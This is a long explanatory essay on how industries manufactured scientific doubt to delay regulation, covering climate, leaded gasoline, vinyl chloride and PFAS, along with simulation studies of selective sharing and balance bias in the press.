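Reviewers and delegates had asked for changes to chapter 8 as well as to the summary. Santer made the changes to the chapter in early December, in consultation with his co-authors. He clarified some passages and removed a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group, authorized the edits, and the full IPCC accepted the report in Rome later that month.

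In May 1996 the trade newspaper Energy Daily, relying on a coalition press release, reported that the IPCC had suppressed scientific uncertainty in chapter 8. On June 12 The Wall Street Journal published an opinion article by Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences who chaired the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank. Seitz wrote that he had never witnessed a more "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process", and he blamed Santer. He had not attended the meetings or contacted Santer. The timing was useful to opponents of a treaty, because governments were to meet in Geneva the next month to discuss binding limits on emissions.

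Seitz's best evidence was a handful of deleted sentences. According to one, no study to date had "positively attributed" any of the observed climate change to human causes. It was fair to ask why that sentence was deleted, but "positively attributed" expresses more certainty than "the balance of evidence suggests", so both statements could have been true. The published chapter also still discussed the uncertainties at length. *Nature* judged in an editorial that the coalition's analysis was politically motivated and generally false, but added that the edits may have caused "a subtle shift" in favor of the report's broad conclusions.

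Santer and about 40 colleagues answered the procedural complaint by saying that IPCC rules had required him to make the changes. Edwards and Schneider, who had himself signed that reply, later read the rules and found them vaguer than that. The rules neither allowed nor forbade edits to a chapter after a meeting had accepted it, so the coalition's reading wasn't absurd. But it was very weak evidence of fraud, since the US government's review had urged the authors to modify the text after Madrid, and no member country backed the complaint.

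The attack failed to sway its intended audience. One IPCC official described it to Brulle as "totally ineffective". In Geneva that July, the American negotiator Timothy Wirth announced that the United States would now support a binding target, quoting the report at length to explain why. BP left the coalition in October. Santer still lost most of a summer's research to answering the charges, and the coalition could do the same to any other author.

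### From uncertain science to an unfair treaty

With the U.S. administration now in favor of binding limits, the coalition turned to the Senate, which has to ratify treaties. Its chief executive, William O'Keefe, said it met with members of Congress every week. The coalition also helped Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel gather support for a resolution on the coming climate treaty, and the Senate passed the resolution 95 to 0 in July 1997. The Byrd-Hagel resolution required that developing countries accept limits too and that the treaty not seriously harm the American economy. Neither condition required senators to doubt the science in chapter 8.

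That September the coalition and several trade associations launched a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". Their ads warned of higher gasoline prices and damage to the economy. In December, negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set targets for rich countries but none for developing ones, so it failed the Senate's first condition.

Fairness between countries is a legitimate question that can't be settled with a climate model. Rich countries had produced most past emissions and poorer ones would produce a growing share of future emissions, so people who agree on the warming can still disagree about who should pay.

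The argument about cost was also legitimate in principle, but the coalition shared evidence selectively. In 1998 it circulated a study it had commissioned that put the direct impact on a family of four at $2,700. A trade newspaper cited another coalition-sponsored study to warn of costs up to $120 billion, against White House estimates of $7 billion to $12 billion. Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of the coalition's studies, later acknowledged that they had intentionally not fully examined the cost of doing nothing.

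Doubt about the science also strengthened the argument about cost, because a cost is harder to justify when its benefit is uncertain. Mobil combined the two arguments in a 1997 advertisement: "the science is not conclusive; the economics could be devastating".

### The 1998 plan

The American Petroleum Institute was also still disputing the science. In April 1998 The New York Times reported on a leaked draft of the "Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan", written by a team the institute had assembled. The team included employees of Exxon, Chevron and the Southern Company, an electric utility. It also included Steven Milloy of The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, the front group that Philip Morris had created to fight the EPA over secondhand smoke.

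The planners listed the conditions under which "Victory will be achieved". Average citizens would recognize uncertainties in climate science, and those uncertainties would become part of the "conventional wisdom". News coverage would show "balance". Industry leaders would understand the uncertainties and become better ambassadors to policymakers. People who promoted the Kyoto treaty on the basis of existing science would appear "out of touch with reality". To achieve this, the planners proposed to recruit and train scientists who had no long record in the public debate.

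These goals all concern what people believe, and none depends on what researchers might find. The planners named no result that would have led them to call off the campaign. Their plan is about as close to a written statement of strategic doubt as any document in the climate record.

The institute, however, treated the draft as a proposal, and Brulle found no evidence that the coalition ran a major public relations campaign in 1998. A coalition official told him that most member companies thought the Senate had already blocked the treaty, so "the appetite just wasn't there".

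President Bill Clinton never submitted Kyoto to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. In a letter to Hagel and other senators, Bush objected to the treaty mainly on grounds of fairness and cost, saying that it exempted 80 percent of the world and would harm the economy. These objections matched the two Byrd-Hagel conditions. He cited the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" in the same letter, but as a reason not to regulate carbon dioxide from domestic power plants.

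Talking points for a White House meeting with the coalition in June 2001 included the line "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you". This may have been flattery, and 95 senators had taken much the same position four years before. Brulle nevertheless told Grist that the coalition was an "enormous success". The record shows that the coalition won access and got the result it wanted, but not that the treaty would have passed without it.

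The industry kept preparing objections to the IPCC. In July 2001 Lenny Bernstein, by then a consultant, wrote a critique for the American Petroleum Institute titled *Critical Issues in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Third Assessment Report* (Bernstein, 2001). In one section he asks whether the IPCC knows enough to assess climate change at all. A copy of the critique ended up in White House files.

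### Was it a legitimate debate?

ExxonMobil maintains that it took part openly in a scientific discussion. It points to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists and says its critics rely on "deliberately cherry-picked statements" from its files. It has a good case on the research, since Supran and Oreskes agree that the company did not suppress climate science and contributed to it. Haroon Kheshgi, its principal climate scientist, was a contributing author of chapter 8, which ExxonMobil lists among its publications.

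In 1997 Mobil's advertisements told readers that scientists could not say what part people played in climate change. An Exxon employee had helped write the assessment chapter that gave an answer, which makes the advertisements harder to defend. The two companies merged in 1999. In 2000 an ExxonMobil advertisement titled "Unsettled Science" used a temperature record from the Sargasso Sea, part of the Atlantic, to play up natural variation. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had produced the record, called this use of it "very misleading". In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, said that climate models weren't good enough to tell what 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would do compared with 450. Exxon had calculated in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C.

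Honest participants in a debate can stress a theory's weak points, but they don't usually tell specialists one thing and the public another for 15 years.

In Swarup (2020), *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development objected that Supran and Oreskes had examined fewer than 3% of the available advertisements, and that they had treated Exxon and Mobil as one, although Mobil placed most of the advertisements. The second objection had some force, because Exxon didn't contradict itself if Mobil, then a competitor, disagreed with it. In Supran and Oreskes (2020), *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, they responded that at most 4% of the advertisements took any position on human-caused warming, so a small sample was to be expected. They then checked 1,448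 advertisements and reached the same conclusion for Exxon, Mobil and the merged company separately. They also presented a 1983 Mobil report which warned that doubled carbon dioxide might warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C and lead to restrictions on fossil fuels.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Swarup cited a critical review of the study without mentioning that ExxonMobil had hired the reviewer, who wrote it for the company's defense against lawsuits. Supran and Oreskes received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund for the original study, and both have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. They disclosed this, and anyone can repeat their count of the documents.

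The courts have not settled whether the advertisements misled the public about the science. According to Columbia Journalism Review, New York's suit was the first climate case against ExxonMobil to reach trial, and the company won. But New York had accused it of defrauding investors about the risks of climate change, so the judge did not have to decide that question.

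## How did chemical companies delay rules one substance at a time?

A rule on a single chemical usually depends on a few officials and their expert advisers, so chemical companies put more effort into controlling what those people could know and less into advertising. The makers of leaded gasoline did this for about forty years before anyone challenged them effectively. Fossil-fuel companies, by contrast, had to win over voters and senators because a climate treaty would have affected the whole economy.

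### Leaded gasoline and the Kehoe rule

General Motors discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923. Workers who made tetraethyl lead began to hallucinate insects. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) reports 13 to 15 known deaths and more than 300 cases of psychosis. In May 1925 the makers suspended sales, and the Surgeon General held a conference on whether the fuel also endangered the public.

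Robert Kehoe, a young physician General Motors had hired to investigate the plants, told the conference that sales would stop at once "if it can be shown" that an actual hazard existed. He argued that something so useful should not be discarded "on the basis of opinion". Historians call this position the Kehoe rule.

The rule had some appeal because the critics had little data on exhaust fumes and the fuel did make engines more efficient. One doctor proposed the reverse, withholding the fuel until someone showed conclusively that it was not poisonous, but nobody could have met that standard either. As Nriagu (1998) explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Kehoe's version suited the industry whether or not the fumes were harmful. If they were harmless, the companies had been right to sell the fuel, and if they were harmful, proving it would take decades,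 while the companies kept the profits and the public bore the risk.

A government committee reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use might slowly poison some people, and it urged further study. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice and left that study to the industry. The lead industry built him a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, paid all but a dollar of his yearly salary and financed most of his research. He was also medical director of Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents on the additive. For the next 50 years, Needleman writes, nearly all the money for lead research came from industry, and most of it went to Kehoe.

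Kehoe needed people without lead exposure for comparison. He tested workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle the additive, found lead in their blood, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that the plant had contaminated these workers, he tested villagers in Mexico and found lead in them too. He had also found lead in their dishes but dismissed it. Since both comparison groups had taken in lead, he could not tell how much, if any, an uncontaminated person would have.

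### Patterson's challenge

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead isotopes to date the earth, but stray lead kept contaminating his samples. He built an ultraclean laboratory, and in 1965 he published an estimate that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Patterson said the lead levels Kehoe called normal were typical but not natural. Kehoe had reviewed the manuscript and recommended publishing it so that Patterson could display his ignorance.

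Patterson said visitors from Ethyl offered to fund research that would have served their cause. Afterward he lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute. The timing is suspicious but does not prove retaliation.

At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe said that lead poisoning had not been found in young children with less than about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. He counted only illness that a doctor could recognize. Patterson replied that the body responds to a poison gradually, with no sudden step from no harm to harm. LEAD Action News' *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (1994) quotes a 1993 National Academy of Sciences panel that associated about 10 micrograms per deciliter, roughly an eighth of Kehoe's figure, with poorer growth and school achievement.

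The industry also influenced expert committees. When the EPA commissioned an academy report on airborne lead, the academy left Patterson off the panel, along with three other specialists who had raised alarms. It made Kehoe a consultant and asked a DuPont scientist to write the sections on adult health and on lead additives. The EPA declined to rely on the 1972 report, but the industry cited it as evidence that leaded gasoline was safe, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*.

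The EPA ordered a reduction in leaded gasoline in 1973. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the order and directly rejected Kehoe's standard, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm. Nriagu estimates that Americans had burned more than six million tons of lead in gasoline by 1985. American children's average blood lead fell from 15 micrograms per deciliter in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s.

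### The complaint against Herbert Needleman

Needleman, who wrote the history of Kehoe and Patterson, was himself a target. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on tests of intelligence, language and attention. The industry asked for his data, and he refused, though he shared it with other scientists.

In 1990 he agreed to help the Justice Department in a pollution suit against three lead companies. Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, two psychologists who were defense witnesses, spent two days examining his printouts. After the companies settled for $63 million, a lawyer whose firm had represented Ethyl and DuPont sent the psychologists' critique to the National Institutes of Health as a complaint of scientific misconduct. Ernhart told Education Week (1992) that an industry-linked group had funded her research with about $60,000 a year for about six years.

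They argued that Needleman had not properly adjusted for other influences on intelligence, had excluded children in a biased way, and had run so many tests that some were bound to look positive by chance. Scientists normally debate such criticisms in journals. The EPA had already considered similar ones. Reanalyses, including one by the agency's own policy office, had confirmed the association. In *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (1992), Needleman describes fighting for an open hearing, where Scarr agreed that she had no specific charge of misconduct to make. This is his own account, but the university's hearing board unanimously cleared him in May 1992.

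In 1994, federal investigators also found no misconduct, but they found that he had misrepresented some of his procedures and published misplotted graphs, and they told him to correct the record (Sklaroff 1994, *Health Column*). They did not find that the mistakes had changed his conclusions, according to his obituary in Valley News. His critics had caught real errors, but these could have been corrected without a misconduct case that took up years of his time. By his count, other researchers had replicated the finding more than a dozen times.

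Companies can also complain about the people who review the science. In 2007 the EPA removed the toxicologist Deborah Rice as chair of a panel on the flame retardant deca, after the chemical industry's trade association objected that she had already taken a position on deca. Needleman (2008) argued in *The Case of Deborah Rice* that her removal had little to do with science.

### Vinyl chloride and the forecast of ruin

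In January 1974, the chemical company B.F. Goodrich announced that three workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer so rare that three cases in one factory could hardly be a coincidence. The workers had made PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. *Deceit and Denial*, by the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, documents that American manufacturers already knew an Italian researcher had produced the same cancer in rats. They had agreed with the European companies sponsoring his work to keep it confidential.

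After the deaths, the companies could no longer plausibly deny the hazard, so they argued about how much exposure to allow and what limiting it would cost. The workplace limit had been 500 parts per million. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed allowing no detectable exposure, then settled on one part per million. Manufacturers said they couldn't meet it. A study for the plastics industry's trade association forecast that shutting down the industry would eliminate up to 2.2 million jobs and $65 billion to $90 billion in production.

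The industry did not shut down. Goodrich developed a way to recover leftover gas from the plastic for reuse, and manufacturers met the limit within a few years. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later estimated that the industry spent $228 million to $278 million to comply.

That is less than half a percent of $65 billion, but the two figures measure different things. The trade association's study estimated the cost of a shutdown, but the question was whether the rule would cause one. The government's estimate of about $1 billion was a fairer forecast, though still roughly four times too high. Forecasters tend to price existing equipment, and a company has little reason to invent something cheaper until a rule requires it. An inflated forecast is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, though it can still delay a rule. Makers of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also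 warned of heavy costs.

### What DuPont and 3M knew about PFAS

DuPont and 3M avoided most of this public argument because outsiders knew little about PFAS. Gaber and colleagues searched a database of medical research for papers on their toxicity and found only 66 from before 1980. DuPont's toxicologists had found as early as 1961 that related Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers at low doses. In 1979 DuPont's laboratory gave two dogs a single dose of a form of C8, and both died within two days. By 1990 the company had linked C8 to testicular tumors in rats, by 1994 it knew of a possible increase in prostate cancer at a 3M plant, and one document includes a request to destroy it.

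American law required companies to tell the EPA about substantial risks from their chemicals. In 2004 the agency accused DuPont of failing to do so for C8. The company settled for $16.45 million, less than 2% of its annual revenue from the chemical.

How long the companies knew of a risk before the public did depends on the harm. Gaber and colleagues give forty years in their summary and at least 21 in their results. The forty-year figure seems to run from the 1970 note on C8's toxicity to the 2011 findings of human disease, which were a different kind of evidence. For birth defects, the gap was more than thirty years. Researchers outside the companies had some information during this time. In 1980, 3M's medical director published evidence that fluorochemicals were accumulating in workers' blood, and studies of liver damage and tumors in animals appeared over the following decade.

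The 39 documents contained little sign that the companies paid for favorable research, but these documents all came from one lawyer's lawsuits. However, *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* describes other internal files that set out a strategy to "command the science" on PFAS.

### How a reanalysis makes an effect disappear

DuPont's physician reported in 1978 that elevated liver enzymes were nearly four times as common among people working near Teflon as among workers elsewhere. The company had two laboratories retest the samples. Their results were correlated, but the laboratories defined "normal" differently. DuPont used the more lenient definition and reported "no conclusive evidence" of a health problem caused by work.

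An analyst can get a similar result by changing whom a study counts, how long it runs or whom it uses for comparison. Suppose 200 people work in the dusty part of a factory and 800 work elsewhere on the site. At other factories, 1% of people in similar jobs die of a certain cancer over 30 years, so we would expect two deaths among the 200, but six die of it. The other 800 die of it at the ordinary rate, which adds eight deaths.

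| Analysis | Deaths | Expected | Ratio | Probability of at least this many deaths by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusty area, 30 years, compared with similar workers | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.7% |
| All 1,000 workers pooled | 14 | 10 | 1.4 | 14% |
| Dusty area, stopping at 20 years | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 8% |
| Dusty area, compared with the general public | 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 8% |

Only the analysis in the top row is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pooling the workers dilutes the effect. Stopping early leaves out cancers that take decades to develop. Comparing factory workers with the general public makes the workers look healthy, because the public includes people too sick to hold a job and so has a higher death rate. An honest analyst could defend any of these choices, and many studies of workers do use the public for comparison. The abuse is trying several and publishing whichever one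 removes the effect.

The choice of comparison group affected the conclusions in a dispute over chromium in Chinese well water. In 1987 the physician Zhang JianDong reported high cancer rates in villages with polluted wells. ChemRisk, a consulting firm working for a California utility that faced lawsuits over chromium, obtained his data. In 1997 a paper under the names of Zhang and a colleague compared the polluted villages with one another and concluded that chromium was probably not to blame. The journal retracted the paper in 2006 because it had not disclosed the consultants' role. ChemRisk defended the work. California state scientists then compared the villages with nearby areas that had clean water and found that stomach cancer deaths were about 80% higher in the polluted villages.

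The National Education Policy Center notes that product-defense firms now market this kind of service. The firms' scientists also testify for clients. In 2003 one firm, the Weinberg Group, offered to help DuPont with C8 and advised it to "shape the debate at all levels". The pitch shows what the firm thought a client would buy, but it doesn't prove what DuPont did.

### The Data Quality Act

To benefit from reanalyzing a study, a company needs the data and an agency that will listen. A 1998 law, the Shelby Amendment, let the public request data from much federally funded research. In December 2000, Congress passed the Data Quality Act without hearings, as a short provision in a large spending bill. Jim Tozzi, a former White House budget official turned industry consultant, drafted it. The tobacco industry had already worked with oil and steel trade groups to change how officials evaluate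 research, according to *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained*.

The Act requires federal agencies to ensure the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of information they publish, and lets anyone affected request a correction. If the agency refuses, the petitioner can appeal to the same agency. Companies could already sue over a finished rule, but the Act let them formally contest a scientific report years before any rule existed. The Washington Post counted 39 petitions with broad policy implications in the law's first 20 months. Businesses, trade groups or their lobbyists filed 32 of them.

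In 2002 Tozzi's organization and farm groups petitioned the EPA over the weedkiller atrazine, which some studies had found disrupted hormones in frogs. The petitioners argued that the EPA could not rely on such findings because it had not yet approved a standard test for hormone effects. The agency later agreed that it could not regulate atrazine for hormone effects without such tests. The EPA's scientific advisers also considered the frog studies inconclusive, so the petition may not have decided the matter, but its argument would have excluded strong studies too.

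Environmental groups can use the Act too, and agencies do publish errors. Its force is limited because a federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that it gives petitioners no right to a court-ordered correction. But even a weak petition takes up the time of the scientists who have to answer it. Pressure can also come from inside the government, as when the US military contested the EPA's assessment of the solvent TCE.

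### Tactics the industries shared

White and Bero (2010), in *Corporate Manipulation of Research*, compared internal documents from five industries: tobacco, drugs, lead, vinyl chloride and those that expose workers to silica dust. They identified six strategies. Gaber and colleagues then read each PFAS document for the same six and found four, all of which also appear in the lead and vinyl chloride cases:

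- steering which questions researchers ask;
- suppressing unfavorable results;
- distorting public discussion of the research;
- shaping the scientific standards that regulators use.

They did not find the other two, which were funding favorable research and taking it directly to decision makers.

Goldberg and Vandenberg built their list of 28 tactics from five other cases, and the one most like those described here involves the maker of atrazine. Suppression appeared in four of the five. The tactics they found in all five include exaggerated language, as in the vinyl chloride forecasts, and influence over government, as in Kehoe's sway over the Public Health Service. They also sorted the tactics by audience. Attacks on a study's design, for instance, are aimed at scientists, who know enough to take them seriously.

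The lists agree partly because Gaber and colleagues looked for strategies that White and Bero had already named, and because all three teams relied heavily on documents that companies had surrendered in lawsuits. None of the teams can tell how common these tactics are among chemical companies that never had to open their files.

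## Why does manufactured doubt work, and how much delay did it cause?

Companies that fought regulation seldom needed to fake results. When a harm is real but hard to measure, some honest studies will miss it. Anyone who passes along only those studies can mislead even an official who reasons correctly from what she sees. Philosophers of science have used simulations to work out when this tactic succeeds. Estimating how many years of delay it caused is much harder.

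### One propagandist among honest scientists

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates groups of 4 to 50 scientists trying to find out which of two options is better. Option A is familiar and succeeds half the time. Option B is new and succeeds slightly more often, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. For tobacco, A might stand for leaving cigarettes alone and B for restricting them.

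Each scientist begins with a random level of confidence in B. In every round, those who favor B test it a set number of times, while those who favor A stick with A and learn nothing new from it. The scientists share their results with their neighbors in the network, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should shift a belief. A run ends when all the scientists are more than 99% sure of B or all have given up on it.

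The policymakers in the simulation run no tests. They start out leaning toward A and listen to some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who looks through every scientist's results and forwards only those in which B happened to do badly. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing. Nobody falsifies data or suppresses a study, yet in many runs the scientists correctly settled on B while the policymakers became almost certain of A.

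On average, in each round the scientists multiply a policymaker's confidence in B by a factor above 1, and the propagandist multiplies it by a factor below 1. If the product of the two factors is below 1, she drifts away from the truth, and the longer the scientists take to agree, the further she drifts. Earlier simulations had suggested that slow agreement is good for science because it stops researchers from settling too soon on a wrong theory, but when a propagandist is active, it can help the scientists while harming the public.

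The propagandist did best when B was only slightly better than A, when studies were small, and when each policymaker listened to few scientists. Adding scientists often helped the propagandist too, because a larger field produces more misleading results to collect, while a busy policymaker still hears from the same few people.

### Seventeen studies out of a hundred

Suppose a product is harmful, and each observation in a study points to harm with probability 0.6. If the product were safe, that probability would be 0.4. An observation that points to harm should multiply an official's odds that the product is harmful by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and one that points to safety should divide them by 1.5. So if *x* observations out of 10 point to harm, the study should multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of *x* − (10 − *x*), or 2*x* − 10. This exponent is the study's score.

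An average honest study has six observations pointing to harm and four pointing to safety, for a score of +2. Ten such studies total +20, which would move an official from even odds to odds of about 3,300 to 1 that the product is harmful.

Now a company runs 100 studies of the same size and releases only those with four or fewer observations pointing to harm. The chance of getting exactly *x* is the number of ways to choose *x* observations from 10, times 0.6 to the power *x*, times 0.4 to the power 10 − *x*. For *x* = 4 that is 210 × 0.1296 × 0.0041, or 11.1%. The other rows work the same way, with rounded figures:

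| Observations pointing to harm | Expected studies out of 100 | Score of each | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.1 | −2 | −22.3 |
| 3 | 4.2 | −4 | −17.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −6 | −6.4 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.2 | −10 or −8 | −1.4 |
| All released studies | 16.6 | | −47.0 |

For an official who reads the ten honest studies and the company's 17, the total score is, on average, 20 − 47 = −27. If she started at even odds, she now thinks the odds are about 57,000 to 1 that a harmful product is safe. The total varies by chance, but it leads her to the wrong conclusion about 95% of the time. If the company had released all 100 studies, they would have scored about +200 and settled that the product is harmful.

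This takes money. The company has made 1,000 observations to the honest scientists' 100, and 24 honest studies would have been enough to cancel its 17. At this study size, it therefore has to outspend independent researchers by more than four to one. That margin is not prohibitive for the tobacco industry. Philip Morris planned to spend ten times as much per year contesting one study of secondhand smoke as the study cost.

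The margin depends heavily on the size of the studies. Weatherall and colleagues found that a propagandist with a fixed budget always does best by splitting it among the smallest possible studies. At the extreme, the company could call each of its 1,000 observations a study and publish the 400 or so that point to safety, for a score of −400.

With ten studies of 100 observations each, the tactic nearly stops working. On average, 60 of a study's 100 observations point to harm, give or take about five, and the chance that fewer than 50 do is 1.7%. The company can expect 0.17 misleading studies from the ten, and about 84% of the time it will have none to release. Its expected score shrinks from −47 to between −1 and 0, although the total number of observations is the same.

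The company may not need to run any studies. If 100 independent teams have already run them, it can pick out the same 17 from the journals, much as the tobacco industry's 1954 booklet collected skeptical excerpts for doctors. This is cheaper than doing research, and the studies don't have a company's name on them. For these reasons, Weatherall and colleagues judge selective sharing more effective than industry-run science when a field is large and its studies are weak. The policymakers in their model sometimes counted a study twice because they heard about it from both its author and the propagandist. Removing the double counting made the propagandist less effective, but the overall pattern remained.

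All of this assumes that the official takes each study at face value. Suppose she knew that the company had run 100 studies and released 17. A safe product would have yielded about 63 studies fit for release, so she could infer that the product was almost certainly harmful. The company therefore has to hide how many studies it ran as well as what they found. She could also discount any evidence that someone might have filtered, but some sensible-looking rules for distrusting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently split.

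Weatherall and colleagues argue that their model's results, together with the historical record, give strong reason to think the tobacco campaign was an important cause of the long delay over cigarettes. The model fits secondhand smoke better than it fits smoking. Secondhand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by about a fifth, so many sound studies of it will find no significant effect. Smoking raises the risk many times over, so there are few misleading studies for the companies to publicize. To dispute the evidence on smoking, they relied more on insisting that statistics prove nothing and on paying for research into other causes, two tactics the model doesn't include.

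### Paying for a method instead of a result

Barnes and Bero could not tell whether tobacco money had changed reviewers' minds or had gone to people who already agreed with the industry. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, showed that funding people who already agree is enough to mislead a whole field. Their example is a class of heart drugs.

An irregular heartbeat sets off most heart attacks, so cardiologists hoped that drugs to steady the heartbeat would prevent them. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs might make some patients worse. His group judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and others checked whether the drugs made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks.

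Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick method. The companies also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs. When another researcher they supported found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. The funded scientists published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Soon even researchers without industry money were using the quick method. Then in 1989 a large randomized trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

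Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him, and some industry-funded scientists helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection. To test whether it could work without corrupting anyone, they simulated 20 scientists testing a drug that succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 50% for no treatment. Each scientist's method made the drug look somewhat better or worse than it was. A company gave extra funding to the scientists whose methods made the drug look better. They ran more trials, and newcomers tended to learn their methods from the most productive scientists, so the methods that favored the drug spread.

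The more the company paid, the less often the group reached the truth. If everyone used the same method, the company had nobody to favor and the effect disappeared. Public grants made matters worse when they went to the most productive scientists, because industry money had made some of them productive. Grants helped when the public funder ignored industry-funded work.

Holman and Bruner modeled scientists who can't be corrupted, so their simulation can't measure how common corruption is. It does mean that funding can change a field's conclusions even when a researcher in that field can truthfully say it never changed her own.

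A company can also choose which research to support based on its topic. The tobacco industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose sound work tied lung cancer to asbestos. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls this "industrial distraction" and notes that companies often use it to shift blame from a product's design to its users.

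### When reporters give both sides

From 1949 to 1987, the U.S. Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to give balanced coverage of controversial public issues. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who follows such a rule, reporting one result for each side in every round. They compared this with reporting two results at random and with reporting everything. Balanced reporting never made policymakers' beliefs more accurate than the alternatives, and often made those beliefs much less accurate. The policymakers still moved toward the truth, but more slowly.

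In the worked example, studies that point to harm score +3.9 on average, and those that point to safety score −2.8. A reporter who pairs one of each gives readers a net +1.1, while two studies picked at random would give them +4 on average. Readers of the balanced reporter therefore need almost four times as many articles to learn the same amount.

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured this habit in climate coverage. They drew a sample of 636 news articles that four leading American newspapers, including The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, published from 1988 to 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether people were contributing to warming:

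- 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes;
- 35% presented both views but emphasized the human contribution;
- 6% emphasized doubt about it;
- 6% presented only the human contribution.

In 1988 and 1989, most of the coverage emphasized the human role. In 1990, it began presenting both sides, as a small group of skeptical scientists became regular sources and politicians began to cite them.

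Boykoff and Boykoff treated balanced articles from 1990 onward as departing from the science. That is too strict for the early years, because the IPCC did not report a discernible human influence on climate until 1995. A reporter who gave both sides in 1991 may have described the evidence fairly. The criticism is much stronger for articles from the late 1990s.

They also found that 78% of articles on what to do about warming were balanced, and counted this as bias too. But whether to make emissions cuts mandatory is partly a question of values, so reporters have good reason to quote both sides. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) objected that they had misjudged how science bears on policy, and that surveys had repeatedly found that most Americans accepted the scientific consensus anyway. If so, balanced coverage affected the public less than the word "bias" suggests, though it could still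 have given senators who were reluctant to act something to cite.

The habit didn't last. Max Boykoff later found that by 2005 and 2006 the same papers were no longer significantly out of line with the consensus, according to Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?* American papers may still have been unusually tentative. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* cites a comparison of 2001 and 2007 coverage in which two American newspapers used twice as many hedging words as two Spanish ones to describe the same science.

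### When scientists become too cautious

Manufactured doubt may also affect experts. In *Seepage* (2015), Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argued that researchers can absorb an argument they know to be false, even while rebutting it. Scientists whom critics call alarmists may play down a threat to avoid fitting the stereotype. If a few dissenters get most of the attention, members of the majority may think they are outnumbered and keep quiet. People also tend to believe that propaganda works better on others than on themselves, so they don't guard against it.

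Their case study was the "pause", about 15 years when the planet warmed somewhat more slowly than before. Contrarians said that global warming had stopped. Climate scientists then wrote many papers about the slowdown, often calling it a pause or hiatus themselves. The *Seepage* team examined more than 40 of these papers, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*. Lewandowsky's own summary, *Seepage* on Shaping Tomorrow's World, points out that scientists had made no comparable effort to explain earlier periods of unusually fast warming.

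That asymmetry is suggestive, but at least part of it has a simpler explanation. Scientists usually investigate when measurements fall short of expectations, and the public was asking about this shortfall. Lewandowsky says that none of the papers was wrong and that all of them supported the reality of warming, so the case is evidence that scientists changed their vocabulary and what they paid attention to, not that they lowered their estimate of the danger. Climate scientists disagreed about the argument. In *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University says the results "strike a chord with me", and Lewandowsky replies to a long critique by Richard Betts of the UK Met Office.

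### Did the money change what people said?

Some of the years between a finding and a law would have passed even without a doubt campaign. Landman and Glantz could attribute two and a half years of delay to the obstruction of the EPA's report on secondhand smoke because they could trace particular obstacles through the files. To measure the delay caused by an entire industry, one would have to estimate which laws would have passed, and how many people would have smoked, without its campaign. Experts in the tobacco lawsuits faced the same difficulty when they tried to calculate the health costs of the industry's misconduct.

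Researchers have had more success with smaller questions. The Yale sociologist Justin Farrell examined climate writing from 164 organizations that disputed human-caused warming. According to Common Dreams (2015), his computer analysis covered more than 39 million words written between 1993 and 2013. The groups with corporate funding wrote about different things from the rest, giving more space, for instance, to the ideas that the climate changes in natural cycles and that carbon dioxide is beneficial.

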